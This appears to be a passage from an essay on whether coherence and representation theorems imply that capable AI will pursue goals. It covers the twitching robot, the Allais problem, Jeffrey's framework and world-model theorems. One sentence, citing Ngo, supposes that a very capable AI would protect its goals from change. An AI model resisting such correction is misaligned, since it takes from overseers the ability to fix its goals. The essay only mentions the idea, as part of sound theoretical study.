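He concludes that if we can't see an agent as having consistent utilities, it must be throwing away something it wants, and that enough optimization will remove any waste humans could notice. A machine much more capable than we are will therefore look to us like an expected utility maximizer. He claims only that we won't catch its mistakes, not that it will be perfectly coherent, since perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He also says that his examples aren't proofs, and points to Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.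 Thornley's objections to that step, including the possibility of incomplete preferences, still apply.

Another limit of the hospital example is that we can find waste in Robert's budget only because we know he wants to save lives. If he wanted to approve requests in alphabetical order instead, he might let hundreds of people die without wasting anything he cared about.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this freedom into an objection. As Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reports it, any behaviour at all maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor is a perfect maximizer. The proof takes three steps:

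1. Call everything that has happened so far, including the robot's own movements, a history. The robot's disposition specifies its next movement after each history.
2. Give a complete history a utility of 1 if every movement in it is the one that the disposition specifies, and 0 otherwise.
3. The robot is then certain to get 1, whatever else happens in the world. A robot with a different disposition, which has a probability q of making some other movement along the way, has an expected utility of 1 − q. So no disposition does better than the robot's own.

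If random numbers drive the twitches, we can count the numbers as part of the history. Nobody can lead this robot into a dominated strategy, because it never loses anything by its own standards. The proof also doesn't use the robot's credences. The robot gets utility 1 in every possible world, so it maximizes expected utility under any prior, whereas Dale's two-witness juror needed a specially built prior to look Bayesian.

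Shah argues that since coherence is compatible with twitching, it can't by itself imply that a capable machine will pursue goals, in the ordinary sense of doing whatever makes certain results more likely. Someone who predicts that it will must also assume something about what the machine cares about. Shah doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object in the universe maximizes utility in the trivial way the twitching robot does, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This seems right. To write down the robot's utility function, we have to list its movements after every history, and we can then predict the robot from the list without mentioning utility. "It tries to keep the room at 20°C"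 is a useful description of a thermostat because it is much shorter than such a list. But no theorem about dominated strategies supports the further claim that capable AI will have a short description of this kind.

### Disappointment in Allais's lotteries

People can use the same freedom to defend their own choices. Yudkowsky gives a simplified version of the Allais problem, in which most people choose A the first time and B the second:

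| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. The first preference requires 0.9v to be less than 1, so v must be below 1.11. The second requires 0.45v to be more than 0.5, so v must be above 1.11.

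Yudkowsky shows how this conflict can lose you money. Suppose a switch is set to A and someone is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing. If it lands tails, you get the option from the first choice that the switch is set to. Before the toss, you face the second choice, where you prefer B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. You now face the first choice, where you prefer A, so you pay another penny to move it back. The switch is at A again, and you would have saved both pennies by leaving it alone.

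Suppose, though, that you would feel terrible if you turned down a certain million and then won nothing. We can count this as a separate outcome with a utility of −d. The first preference now requires 0.9v − 0.1d to be less than 1, which means d must be more than 9v − 10. If v is 1.5 and d is more than 3.5, both of your choices maximize expected utility.

You can also avoid losing money on the switch if you know that you will get a second chance to move it. You can predict that you would pay to move it back to A, because by then the million would be certain. That would leave you where you started but two pennies poorer, so you refuse to pay the first penny. If you don't know about the second chance, you may still lose two pennies, but a Bayes rational person can lose money in the same way when an offer surprises them.

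Yudkowsky anticipates this defence. He accepts that feelings matter, but says that valuing the feeling of certainty doesn't fit the expected utility formalism, where probabilities only serve to weight utilities. That is true if you value a high probability for its own sake, but disappointment happens to you after the draw, so it can be part of an outcome just as wet clothes can. More convincingly, he also asks whether a brief emotion is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. With v at 1.5, the disappointment has to be at least 3.5 times as bad as winning a million is good, and with v at 2 it has to be eight times as bad, which few people would say is true of them.

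The explanation can also be tested if the size of the disappointment stays fixed. With v at 1.5 and d at 4, you should give up a certain million for a 95% chance of $5 million, since that gamble is worth 1.225 (0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 4). If you refuse that gamble too, d must be larger than 4 to explain your choice. The explanation becomes empty only if d can be reset for every choice.

### Broome's limit on redescription

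In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, winning nothing after turning down a certain million differs from simply winning nothing if and only if it is rational to mind the disappointment.

In one of Broome's examples, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. These preferences look cyclic. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering instead. If it is reasonable to care about that, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences don't form a cycle. If it isn't, rationality requires him to be indifferent between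 the two ways of staying at home, and his explanation doesn't justify his preferences. Gustafsson used the same test when he said that the professor with cyclic preferences cannot reasonably care, for its own sake, about having been pumped.

Without some limit of this kind, anyone accused of having cyclic preferences could deny it by counting one outcome as two. But to apply Broome's rule, we first have to decide which differences are worth caring about.

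Broome's rule also doesn't help much with prediction. If we say it is irrational for the robot to care only about making certain twitches, the rule may let us call the robot incoherent, but someone could still build it.

### Credences about one's own acts

Savage's theory does not allow the robot's utility function. It requires an agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. If "having twitched to the left" is an outcome, some of these assignments give the robot that outcome in states where it lay still. Such assignments are impossible, like the miserable wet walk on a dry day.

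Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids this by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. "It rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I get wet" are all propositions. The agent has a credence in each one, including those about its own acts, and ranks them by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true.

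This usually changes nothing for the walker with the umbrella. If the weather is unrelated to what the walker does, leaving the umbrella is still worth 8. But suppose the walker knows that they tend to leave it behind on wet days, so the probability of rain if they leave it is 0.4. Leaving it is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 7 for taking it. Under Jeffrey's original rule, the walker should take the umbrella, even though leaving it behind doesn't cause rain. Many philosophers think this is a mistake and that only the effects of an act should count. They can keep Jeffrey's propositions and change the rule for choosing.

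The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this framework. Its main axiom is that if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is ranked between them in desirability. Another axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose two incompatible propositions, A and B, are equally desirable, and a third, C, is more desirable and incompatible with both. The more probable A is, the more it lowers the desirability of "A or C". So if "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C", A and B are equally probable.

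The agent no longer has to rank impossible acts, but its preferences now determine less. Set the scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Then we can replace the credence P and desirability V of every proposition with

P × (1 + cV) and V / (1 + cV)

for any number c that keeps 1 + cV positive throughout. The new credences still obey the probability axioms and the ranking stays the same. For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain, with a desirability of −1, and 0.5 in dry weather, with a desirability of 1. If c is 0.5, the credences become 0.25 and 0.75, and the desirabilities become −2 and about 0.67. The credences are unique only if desirability has no limit in either direction, since c then has to be zero, or if we add some further assumption.

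An observer can also infer less about an agent's preferences from its choices in Jeffrey's framework than in Savage's. The theorem starts from preferences between propositions such as "it rains" and "it stays dry", which nobody can choose between. Jeffrey's framework better describes an agent that is part of the world it thinks about, but it allows preferences about one's own twitches, so it can't rule out a robot that has them.

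### A bacterium and a rock

John Wentworth thinks that people who call coherence empty because every behaviour maximizes something have usually misunderstood it. He makes an exception for Shah, who told him he knew the point was misleading on its own and used it to make a different one. Wentworth thinks the interesting claim is that a system maximizes utility over specific things that we named in advance. "A bacterium roughly maximizes expected utility" could then be true while the same claim about a rock is false.

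One way to identify wasteful behavior is to name a resource, such as energy. A bacterium that uses twice as much energy as it needs to swim to a patch of sugar has wasted some, whatever its other goals. It needn't value energy for its own sake, just as Robert needn't value the hospital's money that way.

Another way is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world. Wentworth and Lorell prove a small theorem about this case in *a simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In their setup, the current state and the agent's act together determine the next state, with no element of chance.

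Suppose a dish has three spots, one of which has sugar, and an organism has one move left. It can stay where it is or go to either of the other spots. A bacterium goes to the sugar from wherever it starts, which is the best policy if the sugar is worth 1 and the other spots are worth 0. Now suppose something else could make the same moves but always stays put, like a rock. Staying put is the best policy from the left-hand spot only if that spot is at least as valuable as the other two. The same is true of the middle and right-hand spots, so all three must be equally valuable. But then every policy is equally good, so the values don't explain why it stays put.

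There are 27 policies, since each of the three starting points can lead to any of three destinations. Six of them send each starting point to a different destination, so they maximize utility only if all three destinations have equal value. The other 21 also maximize utility for some unequal values.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result by working back from the end:

1. A state's value at an earlier time is the highest final value that the agent could still reach from it. A policy is optimal if every move leads to the most valuable state within reach.
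2. Suppose the agent could reach either A or B from two different states at the same time, and chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable.
3. If the policy leads from A to one final state and from B to another, those final states must also be equally valuable.
4. These equalities can form chains. If the chains connect every final state, the policy is optimal only for equal values. If they don't, we can sort the final states into connected groups and number the groups in an order that fits the agent's remaining choices. The numbers are then unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

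The theorem assumes that no moment before the end is rewarded. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we could reward earlier moments as we liked, every policy would be optimal for some utility function, as in Shah's construction. They compare this to electric fields. Charges in the right positions can produce any field, but where there are no charges, the field has to obey strict equations.

This answers the charge that coherence is always empty, but the theorem excludes less than one might hope. If the organism has ten moves and can reach any spot with the last one, the first nine don't matter, so it can twitch during all nine. Earlier moves matter only if they close off options. Suppose a robot has three units of charge and uses one whenever it twitches. Twitching three times leaves the battery empty, which is optimal if an empty battery is the most valuable final state. The theorem allows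 those values because they are unequal. To exclude the robot, we have to add the premise that having charge is better than having none. A real rock also counts as coherent. It can't move, so it never chooses one spot over another, and any values fit its behavior.

The toy theorem also involves no uncertainty, so it yields values but no credences. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof would fail if there were uncertainty about the current state, and that they would like a version that derives probabilities as well as values.

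### Never in the same state twice

Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that problems arise as soon as we apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to behaviour. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time among outcomes, only one of which will ever happen. But observed behaviour is a series of acts over time, and we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

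Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may like going in circles. Paying $150 to get back to the same state looks incoherent, though, if outcomes are states of the world at a moment. The argument about AI requires outcomes to be states of this kind, and Ngo finds three problems with defining them that way.

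No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo doesn't raise this objection for very capable AI, because such an AI would have reason to protect its goals from change. More seriously, many sensible goals aren't about the state of the world at a single moment. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment isn't enough to determine whether they succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Someone else may want to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honourably also care about how outcomes come about.

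The last problem is that the traveller never returns to the same state. They are older and remember the trip. If we count such differences, no series of choices can reveal an inconsistency.

This also affects Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Suppose each state includes a memory of how the agent got there. Two different states then never lead to the same next state, so the agent can never choose A over B from one and B over A from the other. We can always find values, not all equal, for which its policy is optimal. For instance, we can give each final state a value of minus the number of times the remembered path departs from the policy. So with full memories, values over final states are as permissive as values over histories.

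Ngo concludes that we can call behaviour coherent only relative to the features of the world that people consider important. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He has since lost confidence in his two definitions, though he stands by the general conclusion.

He is right that no theorem determines the features. But an observer can choose them before watching the robot, and then the claim can turn out to be false. Suppose we say that a delivery robot's utility depends only on how many parcels it delivers and how much charge it has left. If it takes a long detour past a fountain every morning, we were wrong, and it would be cheating to add the fountain to its utility function afterwards.

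### Pressure towards coherence

Grace instead replies to Shah that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an onlooker could invent some that fit. In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend.

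An onlooker could explain this by supposing that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. But perhaps it just wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two differently each time. If so, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives both it and its makers a reason to change its behavior. A more consistent assistant may also drive it out of the market. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same for now, but we should expect the second one to leave eventually.

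She also argues that the changes will usually go in one direction. If a creature will trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is very unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. A creature that trades at a consistent rate wastes less, so it is more effective at getting what it wants. On this view, coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more probable without ruling out any behaviour.

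Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that humans are still inconsistent about Allais's lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the pressure may not apply to something without preferences. Her argument is about creatures that already have goals, so it doesn't refute Shah's argument that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals.

The hardest part is defining an inner preference. Her tentative answer is that it is something that tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This definition again describes behaviour, and it gives an onlooker no way to tell the contented couple from the quarrelling one while both cars are parked. Christensen's examples help with people, whose beliefs also affect their fear and sadness. With a machine, engineers would have to find the conflict in the mechanism. The pressure also doesn't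 have to produce a utility function, since Thornley's trader avoids losses while its preferences stay incomplete.

A more recent version of the argument relies mostly on how people make AI. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) argues that competition may over time favour agents that we can model well as maximizing something, because agents with cyclic preferences trade themselves into poverty. Developers also train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. Shah asked for premises of this kind, about where the agent comes from, but we can't infer the agent's goals from them. Levine warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own utility function, especially when it works in conditions unlike those of its training.

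### Reading a map of the world from success

All these arguments are attempts to infer something about an agent from its consistency. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from competence instead. They prove that if an agent is good at achieving enough different goals, anyone who can watch how it responds to those goals can work out how its surroundings behave.

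A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability that each action will lead from each state to each other state. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for other things, such as video generators and learned simulators.) The theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
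- The agent sees the current state fully, and its response to each goal and history isn't random.
- A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, some at once or on the next step and others eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of things in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible one.

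If the true probability of some transition is p, the agent's policy then determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Raising n to 10,001 lowers this bound to 0.0075. Even an agent that is only a tenth as successful as possible reveals the probabilities accurately if its goals are deep enough.

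To see how the proof works, suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a green button and then have it open more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button that goes with the more probable result. When k is 6, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35, so a competent robot presses green. When k is 7, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it presses red. From this switch, we can infer that the median number of openings is seven out of ten, and that the probability of opening is near 0.7. More pushes give a better estimate.

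Savage's bets on coin sequences measured the walker's credence in rain in a similar way, but Savage learned what the walker thought, while we learn about the door from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, not that its preferences are rational. They observe that one might fit a utility function and beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random without learning anything about what it knows. The twitching robot doesn't satisfy their assumptions, because it twitches the same way whatever goal we give it.

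Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about its next step, we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its policy. Such an agent can choose the best action by knowing which one is most likely to work, without knowing how likely it is to work.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

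*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions, so the agent may act at random and may see only part of the state. For random policies, δ has to be below one half, as the door example shows. A robot that chose a button by tossing a fair coin would succeed half the time on every version of the goal. It would therefore always do at least half as well as possible, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement required.

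Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when someone changes their surroundings. A thermostat is not such an agent, because it will make a cold room colder if it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. An agent that did well after every such change would have to respond to what causes what, and an observer who knew its utility function could recover an approximate causal model from its choices.

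These theorems establish more about an agent's mind than any representation theorem does, since they show that its policy must contain accurate information about the world. But they don't show that the agent is Bayes rational. The probabilities in the environment never change, so the theorems don't establish how the agent would revise a credence. They also take the goals or the utility function as given. Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

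We also don't learn how the agent stores the information or whether it uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model. A robot that looked up every movement in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem's conditions if the table was good enough. We could then work out from the robot's choices how often the door opens, although the robot had never estimated it.
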